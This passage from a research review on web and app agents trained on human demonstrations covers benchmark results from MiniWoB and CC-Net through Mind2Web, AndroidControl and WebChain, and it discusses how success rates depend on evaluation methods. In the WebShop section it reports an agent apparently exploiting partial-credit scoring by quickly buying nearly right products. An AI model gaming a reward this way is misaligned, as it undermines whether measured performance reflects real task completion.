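| Source of the passages | Model's answer preferred | Equally good | Total no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned search model | 19.0% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
| Human annotators | 16.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| One search with the original question | 7.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |

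If ties count as half a win, as they did for WebGPT, the cloned system's score is about 26%. WebCPM's models were much smaller than the largest WebGPT and its questions were different, so this does not confirm the 37% estimate, but it is another case of a cloned model doing much worse than the people it imitated. Much of the shortfall came from the writing, since the model's answer still lost 54.5% of the time when it worked from passages that people had collected. The single-search baseline was also weak, because it ranked paragraphs by word matching rather than with a trained model.

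### WebGLM: dropping them

Liu and colleagues trained WebGLM's small retrieval model on GPT-3's choices of which passages to cite instead of on human clicks. They kept best-of-n selection, using a scorer they trained on forum votes.

WebGLM's developers tested it on 200 questions from OpenAI's public WebGPT samples. Evaluators ranked answers from several systems alongside a human answer, with the citations removed. WebGLM, with 10 billion parameters, beat the human answer 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest WebGPT and 18% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The 45% is lower than the 56% OpenAI reported, but the two evaluations used different judges, instructions and formats, and removing the citations hid one of WebGPT's main strengths.

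In another experiment, Liu and colleagues separated the value of browsing from the value of searching at all. They gave WebGLM's answer-writing model passages from different sources and had people rate the correctness of its answers from 0 to 3.

| Source of the passages | Correctness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.98 |
| One search and the trained retrieval model | 2.76 |
| WebGPT's browsing | 2.88 |

One search with a good retrieval model gave about 86% of the improvement that WebGPT's browsing gave. The remaining difference may not be due entirely to imitation, because OpenAI's samples came from the best-of-64 model, in which a reward model chose among 64 browsing sessions. The demonstrations of answer writing had also lost much of their value by 2023. A newer GPT-3, given WebGPT's passages and a worked example in its prompt, scored 2.88 for correctness, compared with 2.89 for WebGPT.

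WebGPT's browsing was much slower than WebGLM's retrieval. In the public samples, the largest WebGPT averaged about 34 actions per question, including nearly four searches and seven clicks on links. Liu and colleagues estimate that this took 52 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for WebGLM's retrieval. Their estimate covers one browsing session. Best-of-64 needs 64 sessions, although they can run at the same time.

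## How did agents learn to click and fill in forms from demonstrations?

WebGPT could only search, read and quote. Starting in 2017, a separate line of research taught agents to press buttons and fill in forms, first on small practice pages and later in a simulated shop. Agents trained only to copy people did badly at first. Results improved greatly once researchers combined much larger sets of demonstrations with reinforcement learning, or started from a pretrained model.

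### World of Bits and the shortage of data

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents operate web pages with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and recorded themselves answering them on real websites, and the platform stored the web traffic so that the pages would not change. Later researchers mostly used the platform's set of small artificial tasks, MiniWoB. Each task is a page of 160 by 210 pixels with an instruction, such as to click a certain button or forward an email. A program checks the outcome and gives the reward. OpenAI later used the codename "World of Bits 2" for the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

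The 2017 team had only 17 hours of human data. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) note in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* that policies trained on this data by behavioral cloning alone solved just 5% more tasks than a random policy.

Reinforcement learning had a different problem. An untrained agent almost never earns a reward. One test used a copy of the Alaska Airlines flight search form, which has over 200 page elements and takes at least 11 actions to complete. An agent acting at random has less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any reward there, so it has nothing to learn from.

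### Using demonstrations to narrow the search

Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, used demonstrations to decide what an agent should try, instead of training it to copy them. Suppose a person forwards an email by clicking its title, clicking "Forward", typing an address and clicking "Send". A program lists many descriptions that fit each action, some narrow ("click an element near the text 'Bob'") and some broad ("click any element of this type"). A workflow is a sequence of these descriptions, one for each step.

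In a new inbox, the agent picks a workflow and, at each step, chooses at random among the actions that fit the workflow's description of that step. When an attempt succeeds, the agent becomes more likely to choose the same descriptions again, and it stores the attempt. A neural network then learns from the stored successes and from its own attempts. The workflows don't depend on what is on the page, so they often fail, but the network needs only occasional successes to learn from. On a form whose layout varied, workflows alone succeeded 9% of the time, while the network trained on their successes reached 100%.

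The team compared workflows with cloning the same 10 demonstrations per task and then applying reinforcement learning. Workflows did better by an average of 42 percentage points on the new tasks the team wrote for the study, which extended the benchmark into MiniWoB++. On several of the hardest tasks, workflows with 10 demonstrations beat cloning with 1,000.

The cloned agents typically failed by pressing "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes or by getting stuck ticking and unticking the same box. They probably submitted too early because every demonstration included that click, while the boxes varied. On a task with 5 to 12 boxes to tick, the workflow method succeeded 84% of the time, while cloning followed by reinforcement learning never succeeded.

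The method depended on a hand-written language for describing actions, and the agent could type only text copied from its instructions. Agents could also find rewards without human demonstrations. In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, an agent called QWeb practiced on automatically generated instructions instead and reached a 100% success rate on several difficult tasks.

### CC-Net: 2.4 million demonstrations

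Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind went back to plain behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning but collected far more data. They paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, which took about 6,300 hours, or roughly nine seconds per demonstration.

People and the agent, CC-Net, controlled the same browser through the same mouse and keyboard signals. At each step, CC-Net received a screenshot and a list of DOM elements. It then chose one of ten types of action, such as moving the pointer to a cell in a 51-by-51 grid, pressing the mouse button, pressing a key, or inserting text from a list supplied with the task.

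Before training, the team removed the roughly 5% of demonstrations that had failed and most of the moments when the person did nothing. They then trained on two losses at once, with equal weight:

L = L_BC + L_RL

L_BC is the behavior cloning loss on the human recordings, and L_RL is a reinforcement learning loss on the agent's own attempts.

The scores below come from the team's per-task results, where 1 means success every time.

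| Task | Cloning only | Cloning and reinforcement learning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named tab | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Click a named button | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tick up to 6 boxes | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Log in with a name and password | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Book a flight | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 104 tasks | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

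Even with 2.4 million demonstrations, the agent trained only to imitate them did well mainly on tasks that needed a single click. Reinforcement learning alone also did much worse than imitation and reinforcement learning together. Booking a flight has over 1.9 billion possible variations, and the demonstrations gave the agent a starting point from which it could find rewards.

CC-Net was human-level on average, but not on every task. It scored zero at deleting a file through a Unix terminal and at repeating a sequence of flashing buttons. It often missed the flashes because it sampled the screen only about twice a second. People scored 0.18 at clicking moving objects, probably because of network lag.

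When the team trained the combined agent on one thousandth of the data, about six hours, it quickly overfitted and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Performance kept rising as they added data, up to the full dataset. This makes the 2017 result easier to understand, since 17 hours is near the bottom of that range.

Training one agent on all 104 tasks worked better than training a separate agent for each, given the same amount of practice per task. Some skills evidently transferred, though the shared agent also had far more practice in total. The comparison included only tasks the agent had trained on, so it does not show that CC-Net could do new ones.

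CC-Net relied heavily on the DOM. Removing the DOM cut its performance by 75%, while removing the screenshot cut it by much less. The DOM in MiniWoB++ is unusually informative because it lists even the shapes in drawings, which an ordinary web page would show only as pixels.

The supplied list of text made typing easier too. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) argues that the list rules out a direct comparison with agents that write their own text. When Humphreys and colleagues removed the list, CC-Net could still fill in forms because it had learned from people to highlight words in the instructions and drag them into the text box.

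The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.30 and 0.94.

### Pretraining made cloning work better

CC-Net was trained from scratch, with a vocabulary of only 370 words. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* (2022), Gur, Nachum and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on 12,000 of the older human demonstrations. The fine-tuned T5 succeeded 48.4% of the time on 56 MiniWoB++ tasks, compared with 32.0% for CC-Net trained by imitation alone on about 200 times as much data. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) reports 67.1% from the same number of demonstrations, using a model pretrained on HTML, the code of web pages.

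These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because the T5 agent picked page elements by number while CC-Net had to move a pointer to the right place. But they suggest that CC-Net's low cloning score was due at least partly to the model, not just to cloning.

Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, then reached 94.2% on those 56 tasks with supervised training alone, slightly above the 93.5% that both people and the full CC-Net scored. The 401,000 demonstrations they trained on came from other models, not people.

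### WebShop: longer tasks in a simulated store

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) criticized MiniWoB for lacking decisions that span several pages. The paper's simulated store has 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowdworkers. The agent searches, opens products, selects options such as size and color, and buys one item. It uses high-level commands such as `search[red shoes]` and `choose[Size 9]`, so it doesn't need to work out where on the screen to click.

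A program scores the purchase with this formula:

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + price within budget) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The price term is 1 if the item is within budget and 0 otherwise, and r_type is low if the item is the wrong kind of product. A request for waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for under $90 has two attributes, one option and a price limit. If the agent buys sneakers that meet every requirement except color, it earns 3/4. The score is the average reward times 100, while the success rate counts only purchases that earn the full 1.

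One model learned to write search queries and another learned to choose what to click from 1,012 human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improved the clicking model.

| Shopper | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: search the request, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

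The experts were the best 7 of 13 trained workers. The average person succeeded 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning without imitation learning first did worse than the fixed rule.

Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the score but not the success rate. The average session fell from 9.4 steps to fewer than 5. The agent also looked at fewer products and selected the right options less often. Partial credit may explain this, because quickly buying a nearly right product still earns most of the reward.

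The agents had more trouble matching what they read to what the customer wanted than they had searching for products. When the team used the original request as the query and let a program with access to the hidden scoring choose the best product and options from the results, success rose to 85.4%.

Always taking the most likely action can help an agent trained on demonstrations avoid its demonstrators' scattered mistakes, but WebShop shows that it can also leave the agent going back and forth between the same pages. Yao and colleagues therefore had their agent choose its actions with some randomness.

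### Pix2Act: reusing demonstrations through another interface

In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained Pix2Act, an agent that takes only screenshots as input. They started with a model that had already learned to predict simplified HTML from pictures of web pages, then trained it on CC-Net's human demonstrations.

These demonstrations did not fit the new agent's browser controls, which ran on Selenium, a browser-automation tool. People had often copied text by highlighting it and dragging it into a box, which Selenium could not do. Scrolling was hard to convert, and some tasks had moving elements that the new system could not follow. Shaw and colleagues kept only 59 of the 104 tasks. The ones they dropped included logging in, forwarding email and booking a flight, which are among the tasks most like ordinary web use.

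The 59 tasks had about 1.3 million demonstrations. The team removed the 6% with low scores and could convert 81% of the rest, which left just under a million.

When trained to imitate people, Pix2Act still did much better than CC-Net. It averaged 66.5 out of 100 on the 59 tasks, compared with 38.7 for CC-Net, which could also read the DOM. Without pretraining on screenshots, Pix2Act scored only 17.1.

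The team then used tree search, in which a program tries several sequences of actions and uses the rewards to find a good one. They trained the agent on the successful attempts, again by supervised learning. Two rounds of search and training raised its score to 96.2, about the same as the full CC-Net (96.3) and higher than the human score (94.3). But the method needs automatic rewards and a website it can reset after each trial, and Shaw and colleagues doubt that many real sites offer these.

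On nine tasks left out of training, the cloned agent scored 28.3, compared with 65.5 when training included them. Pretraining helped here too, since an agent without it scored 7.6. Still, most of the skill did not carry over to new tasks, even within the same benchmark.

### Matching the demonstrator's interface to the agent's

An agent can learn an action from a recording only if it can perform that action. CC-Net could learn the trick of dragging text because it had the same mouse controls as the people it copied. Pix2Act could not, so it was unable to do whole categories of tasks.

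Humphreys and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own project. They trained a version of CC-Net that selected DOM elements directly, which should make clicking easier, but it did worse than the version that used a mouse. The recordings contained many mouse actions with no equivalent in the new interface, and the team had to ignore them during training. They had not tuned this version, so the mismatch may not account for the whole difference.

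Shaw and colleagues could not use the older MiniWoB++ demonstrations because the recordings had no screenshots and too little information to replay the sessions and capture them.

But a matching interface is not enough to make cloning work. CC-Net had a nearly perfect match and still had a low cloning score, while Pix2Act did better with imperfectly converted data and a pretrained model. The interface determined which tasks the data could teach, and pretraining strongly affected how well the agent learned them.

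### What these settings could not show

A MiniWoB page typically has 10 to 50 elements, far fewer than the airline form. Its instructions follow templates, and a program can check immediately whether the agent succeeded. Mistakes also do no harm. Furuta and colleagues point out that on a real site, a wrong password can lock an account and an email can go to the wrong person.

The benchmark also stopped distinguishing good agents from better ones. By 2023, a method that prompted GPT-3.5 with about 100 examples had reached 98.5% on the 56 tasks. That score is weak evidence of how the same agent would handle an unfamiliar website, because training and testing used the same kinds of task, with only the details changed. WebShop had more varied language, but it was a single store with four types of page, and its test requests came from the same pool as its training requests.

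Yao and colleagues tested their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, with 100 requests and no further training. The imitation agent succeeded 27% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, compared with 65% and 40% for people. Some of what the agents had learned therefore worked outside the simulation, but the team had written code to convert the real pages into WebShop's simplified format, and both sites were shops. To test agents on many kinds of website, researchers needed recordings from real sites, which they began to collect on a larger scale in 2023.

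## Do agents trained on recorded sessions cope with websites they have not seen?

Agents trained on recorded sessions keep much of their skill on websites they have not seen, but are less accurate there. On the Mind2Web benchmark, a fine-tuned model got 52% of steps right on websites from its training data and 39% on new ones. More demonstrations improve accuracy in both cases, but a study of phone apps found only about half as much improvement when the app was new.

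### New tasks, new sites and new subjects

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks with human demonstrations from 137 websites popular in the United States. The sites cover travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. Crowdworkers proposed realistic tasks and then recorded themselves doing them, taking 7.3 actions on average. The agent receives a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, but no step-by-step instructions.

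The team used 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three tests:

- 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data
- 177 tasks on new websites, in subject areas that appear in the training data
- 912 tasks in two subject areas, information and services, that the team left out of training entirely

An agent trained on recordings of people booking flights on one airline's website might later have to change a seat on the same site, book a flight with a different airline, or use a government website unlike anything it trained on.

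### Picking one element out of a thousand

The average page in Mind2Web has 1,135 elements, which was too much text for most language models in 2023. Deng and colleagues therefore narrow down the elements in stages. A program first removes those that are invisible or carry little meaning, which leaves about 580. A small language model with 86 million parameters then scores each remaining element by comparing it with the task and the previous actions. The team trained this model on the recordings, using the element the person chose as the right answer and random elements from the same page as wrong ones.

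The 50 highest-scoring elements go to a larger model, Flan-T5, in multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and a "none of the above" option. The elements that Flan-T5 picks go into new questions until only one is left. Flan-T5 also writes the operation, such as the text to type. With the smallest Flan-T5, using multiple choice instead of having the model write out the element raised the share of correct steps on familiar websites from 17.5% to 41.0%.

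If the ranking model leaves out the right element, Flan-T5 cannot choose it. The ranking model included the right element in its top 50 in 88.9% of cases for new tasks, 85.3% for new websites and 85.7% for new subjects. Ranking errors therefore explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar sites.

### What the three tests showed

A step counts as correct if both the element and the operation match the recording. The table gives the share of correct steps for five models. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on Mind2Web and gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples in its prompt. HTML-T5, a model pretrained on the code of web pages, was also trained on Mind2Web. For *ScribeAgent* (2024), Shen, Jain and colleagues trained two models on a different set of recordings and tested them on Mind2Web without further training.

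| Model | New tasks | New websites | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, largest version | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| HTML-T5 | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| ScribeAgent, 7 billion parameters | 39.7% | 41.6% | 41.4% |
| ScribeAgent, 32 billion parameters | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% |

Flan-T5 scored about 13 points lower on new websites, and its drop on new subjects was no larger. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in how websites look and work, not from their subject matter. Success on whole tasks was rare in every setting, because a task counts only if every step is correct. The largest Flan-T5 completed 5.2% of new tasks on familiar websites, 5.1% on new websites and 2.9% in new subjects.

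Most of Flan-T5's drop probably reflects what it had learned about particular websites. The new websites are unlikely to have been harder to use, because in the ScribeAgent results, models that had not trained on Mind2Web did about equally well on all three tests. GPT-3.5 also did about equally well on all three. GPT-4's scores did fall, from 36.2% to 30.1% and 26.4%, but Deng and colleagues could afford to run it on only 50 tasks per test.

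The larger ScribeAgent did worse than HTML-T5 on familiar websites but better on new ones. Its lead on new websites may come from its much larger size rather than better training recordings, since the 7-billion-parameter version did no better than HTML-T5 on any of the tests. The two training collections may also share some popular websites.

### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

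A developer can prompt a large general model instead of training one on particular websites. *WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024) compared the two approaches using 2,337 demonstrations from 155 websites. In each demonstration, one person gives instructions by chat and another carries them out in a browser. The conversations average 43 turns, counting both messages and browser actions, and the goal can change partway through.

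The team trained its models on 969 demonstrations and tested them on 100 others of the same kind. Other tests used new websites, new types of website, websites from other countries, and instructors who could not see the screen. Each turn receives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the model's action resembles the recorded one. A click earns credit for overlapping the recorded element, and typed or spoken text earns credit for resembling the recorded text.

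| Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4 with screenshots, prompted | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 21.2 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 37.0 | 25.2 |

The fine-tuned models scored about a third lower in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones, but still about 2 to 2.4 times as high as prompted GPT-4. GPT-3.5 allows the most direct comparison because the team tested it both prompted and fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised its score by 20.5 points in familiar conditions and by 12.7 points, about 60% as much, in unfamiliar ones.

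Llama 2's score fell from 37.0 to 27.0 on new websites of familiar types, and to 24.3 on new types of website. As in Mind2Web, most of the loss came from changing the website rather than its subject.

The scoring probably exaggerates the advantage of fine-tuning. In one example, a person clicked on an encyclopedia's search box before typing. GPT-4 typed the search term straight into the box, which was equally sensible but received no credit because the recorded action was a click. Fine-tuned models also learned to reply "Alright" as the annotators did, while GPT-4 tended to reply "Understood". Shen and colleagues had the opposite problem on Mind2Web, where ScribeAgent clicked on text boxes before typing but the recordings included only the typing. Models therefore learn some of a project's recording conventions from its demonstrations, which helps them on that project's test but is of little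 use elsewhere.

People do not match the recordings perfectly either. Lù and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the next action at 134 turns, then scored the original human's and the models' actions against the closest of the annotators' choices. The original human scored 48, Llama 2 scored 31 and GPT-4 with screenshots scored 15. Even on these turns, which came from familiar websites, the fine-tuned Llama 2 scored well below the human.

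All these prompted models are several generations old, and current ones are far better at using websites. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar sites is more likely to still hold than the size of the lead over GPT-4.

### How much more data would it take?

The clearest measurement of how accuracy grows with data comes from phone apps, not websites. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 demonstrations of everyday tasks in 833 Android apps. Twenty annotators recorded them over a year. Before each action, the annotator typed a short description of it, so the dataset contains both overall goals ("set an alarm for Saturday at 6") and instructions for single steps ("set the hours to 6").

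The team fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2S model on random samples of 5 to 13,604 demonstrations. They tested it on other sessions from the same pool and on apps absent from training. The table shows the percentage of correct steps, first when the model received only the overall goal and then when it also received an instruction for each step.

| Training demonstrations | Goal only, same pool | Goal only, new apps | With step instructions, same pool | With step instructions, new apps |
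|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

With 100 demonstrations, the model did almost equally well on familiar and new apps, probably because it had learned mostly general things, such as the format of commands and when people scroll. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 demonstrations added 12 points on familiar apps but fewer than 7 on new ones, so the model seems to have learned more about particular apps from the later data. Results on new types of task and new categories of app were similar to those on new apps.

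To save computation, Li and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Enlarging this set also helped only with familiar material. With the full dataset, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 70.8% in the same pool but stayed at about 58.5% on new apps.

Step instructions reduced the gap between familiar and new apps from about 12 points to about 5. The model could usually find the right button in a new app when told the next step, but had more trouble working out which steps the app required. This fits Deng and colleagues' suggestion that a language model can already work out roughly how to book a flight, but not how to do it on a particular website.

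Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew tenfold, so the team extended the trend to estimate how much data a reliable agent would need. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 95% of five-step tasks, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. These are the estimates for agents given only the goal:

| Target | Same pool | Unfamiliar apps and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of steps correct | 1 million demonstrations | 60 million |
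| 99% of steps correct | 2 million | 150 million |

At the original project's pace, its 20 annotators would need about 130 years to record 2 million demonstrations and almost 10,000 years to record 150 million. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on more data may be an expensive but workable way to make agents reliable in familiar apps, though it may not be enough for complex tasks in unfamiliar ones.

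The exact figures deserve little weight. The estimate of 150 million is 11,000 times the size of the training set, and a straight-line trend has to flatten before it reaches 100%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. It covers only PaLM 2S, and a stronger model would probably start from a higher level. Because more than one action is often reasonable, 99% agreement with the recordings may be neither achievable nor necessary. The difference between the two curves is better supported because it appears in the measured data.

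### How much of ScribeAgent's gain comes from familiar tasks?

Recordings can also come from people using software at work, not just from paid annotators. The company Scribe makes a browser extension that records a person's clicks and typing and turns them into a step-by-step guide for colleagues. Shen and colleagues used two months of these recordings from more than 250 domains, including business tools such as Salesforce and HubSpot and shopping sites such as Amazon. The recordings average 11 steps and total about 6 billion tokens. Scribe keeps them private because they come from real users.

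The team first tested ScribeAgent on 1,200 recordings from the same collection as its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version chose exactly the recorded element in 35% of steps, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. In a smaller test that allowed longer pages, it reached 48%, compared with 23% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Each doubling of the training data added about 2 percentage points. But the team split the data by recording, not by website, so ScribeAgent had probably been trained on recordings of other people using many of the same tools.

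WebArena is a better test of unfamiliar sites. Its 812 tasks use working copies of several kinds of website, and an agent succeeds if it achieves the right outcome, whatever route it takes. In Shen and colleagues' system, GPT-4o clarified the task, carried out the chosen actions and decided when to stop. They compared GPT-4o and ScribeAgent as the model that chose the actions.

| Website | GPT-4o chooses actions | ScribeAgent chooses actions | Gain in points |
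|---|---|---|---|
| Forum (Reddit) | 44.7% | 70.2% | 25.5 |
| Software development (GitLab) | 38.2% | 58.8% | 20.6 |
| Shopping | 31.9% | 48.1% | 16.2 |
| Content management | 21.3% | 35.5% | 14.2 |
| Maps | 42.6% | 51.9% | 9.3 |
| All tasks | 34.2% | 51.3% | 17.1 |

ScribeAgent helped on every site, so it had learned more than how to use particular tools. It helped most on the forum and the software site, which the ScribeAgent paper describes as closest to the training data. In a test on 158 of the tasks, those two sites also benefited most when the training set grew from 1 billion to 6 billion tokens. The system completed about 16 more tasks, 10 of them on those sites.

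If the 9-point gain on maps reflects only general skill, then general skill accounts for about half of the 17-point average gain and familiarity for the rest. This is a rough guess, because it relies on the paper's judgment of which sites were closest to the training data, not on a measurement. Shopping tasks also don't fit the pattern, since the recordings included major shopping sites, yet the gain on those tasks was slightly below average.

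### WebChain and the larger datasets of 2026

WebChain, the dataset by Fan and colleagues, has about 13 times as many human sessions as Mind2Web but only three times as many websites. To produce realistic tasks, the team listed each website's features, including filters, sorting options and menus that depend on earlier choices. A language model then wrote tasks that used only those features, and people carried them out on the live sites. Some tasks required logging in, which automated collection usually cannot do.

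The WebChain paper reports training Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion parameters that reads screenshots, on 4,000, 20,000 and 150,000 recorded steps. It calls the largest set "full", although the WebChain dataset contains about 318,000 steps. With more training data, the model succeeded on more held-out steps and correctly followed longer sequences of actions.

This experiment trained the model with reinforcement learning rather than behavior cloning. The model proposed an action for a recorded page and received a reward for matching the recording, partly for the right type of action and partly for the details. A click had to land inside the element the person clicked, and typed text had to contain what the person typed. The model never saw the consequences of its actions on a live website, and a sensible alternative to the recorded action still received a smaller reward. The test also measured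 matches with recorded steps, which came from WebChain itself. There was no stated separation between training and test websites, so the result mainly concerns familiar sites.

Fan and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer by testing their models on six other benchmarks, which cover websites, desktop programs and phones. Training on WebChain raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.1 to 73.5. On AndroidControl's goal-only tasks, its share of correct steps rose from 38.7% to 56.7%. WebChain contains no phone apps, so the model evidently applied some of what it learned from websites to phones.

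A version with 7 billion parameters gained much less, going from 70.9 to 77.4 on average. Its score on AndroidControl tasks with step instructions fell from 72.0% to 62.6%. Before this training, the larger model was already almost as good as the smaller one was afterwards. A larger model may already have the general skills that a small one has to learn from demonstrations, in which case demonstrations would mainly add knowledge of particular websites.

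### More sites or more sessions?

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between recording many sessions on each of a few websites and a few sessions on each of many websites. Existing datasets differ in this respect.

| Dataset | Sessions | Sites or apps | Sessions per site or app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 137 | 17 |
| WebLINX | 2,337 | 155 | 15 |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 833 | 18 |
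| WebChain | 31,725 | 428 | 74 |

More recorded sessions clearly help an agent on websites it has already seen in training. Accuracy on familiar material was still rising at the largest amount of data tested for AndroidControl, ScribeAgent and WebChain, and for CC-Net on its practice pages.

For new websites, the number of sites in the training data probably matters more than the number of sessions, but the evidence is indirect. In Mind2Web and WebLINX, most of the loss came from moving to a new website, even when its subject was familiar. Another hundred sessions on a site already in the training data would teach the agent little about how other sites work. AndroidControl's results also suggest this. Its agents improved slowly on new apps even though the larger training samples contained more apps as well as more sessions, so adding only sessions would probably have helped even less.

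None of these projects varied the number of websites while keeping the number of sessions fixed. One direct test would be to train one model on 100 sessions from each of 100 websites and another on 10 sessions from each of 1,000, then compare them on websites neither had seen. Both would learn from 10,000 sessions, so any difference would come from how the sessions were spread across websites.

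## What do the reported success rates measure?

An agent's success rate depends on the test conditions, and changing them can move the score as much as changing the agent. For example, Wizwand's *Web Navigation on WebVoyager (test)*, a collection of published results, lists 87% on the WebVoyager benchmark for the model behind Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Gupta and colleagues list 70.9% for the same model and benchmark, a figure they took from the developers of another agent. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran Operator on the 300 harder tasks of Online-Mind2Web and scored the same recorded attempts in several ways.

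| Benchmark | Source of the score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Published result | 87% |
| WebVoyager | Another agent's developers | 70.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Automatic judge using GPT-4o | 71.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Human judges | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Automatic judge using o4-mini | 58.3% |

The two automatic scores differ by 13.5 points, although only the model doing the judging changed.

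### Matching a recording or finishing the task

Most of the step accuracies in the previous section came from offline evaluation, which compares an agent's choices with a recording. In online evaluation, the agent acts in a working browser, and a person or a program judges the outcome.

Offline scoring rejects valid alternatives. In the bookshop task, the demonstrator opened the shop's own site, so an agent that chose a map listing with the same hours would fail that step and, under Mind2Web's rules, the whole task. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) notes that completing a task by these rules is different from completing it in a live browser. Mind2Web's saved pages also cover only part of each website, so an agent cannot explore beyond the recorded route.

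But in offline scoring, the agent's errors also don't carry over to later steps. If it picks the wrong link at step 2, step 3 still starts from the page the human demonstrator reached, so the agent never has to notice the mistake and go back.

Some offline tests make each step easier still. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) cut each Mind2Web page down to a window that contained the right element and offered the model at most 64 elements to choose from, so the model never had to scroll to find its target. The main test left out 372 steps, about 6% of the total, because their targets could not be shown. A separate analysis counted those steps as failures.

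These effects work in opposite directions, so an offline score can't easily be converted into an online one. ScribeAgent matched between 40% and 51% of the recorded steps on Mind2Web, depending on its size. If every mismatch had been a real mistake, it would almost never finish a task of several steps. Yet a system that used ScribeAgent to choose its actions completed 51% of the tasks on WebArena, where any route to the right outcome counts. Many of the mismatches were therefore probably harmless, although the WebArena tasks were different and GPT-4o did part of the work.

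WebArena avoids both problems, and researchers can reset its sites after each attempt and check the outcome with a program. But it has only a few sites, and the programs can be too rigid. Xue and colleagues reproduce results in which human experts passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's attempts on a sample of WebArena tasks, while 30.8% passed under the benchmark's own rules.

### The Online-Mind2Web audit

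WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. By early 2025, the developers of Operator and of Browser Use, an open-source agent, were reporting success rates close to 90% on it. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy. A language model had written many of the tasks, starting from Mind2Web tasks, and many needed little navigation.

To test this, they built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It did nothing else on the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 tasks from the team's new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

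The team started the new benchmark by checking 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings, usually because the website had changed since 2023. They kept 167 of the working tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites that block automated visitors, so the benchmark is still somewhat easier than the open web.

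The team then ran six agents. Each task began on a specified website, and the agents were told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. A task is easy if a person needs up to 5 steps, medium if they need 6 to 10, and hard if they need 11 or more. The breakdown by difficulty comes partly from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page, which tracks scores on the benchmark. Operator's medium and hard figures are calculated from Xue and colleagues' averages.

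| Agent | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 83.1% | about 58% | about 43% |
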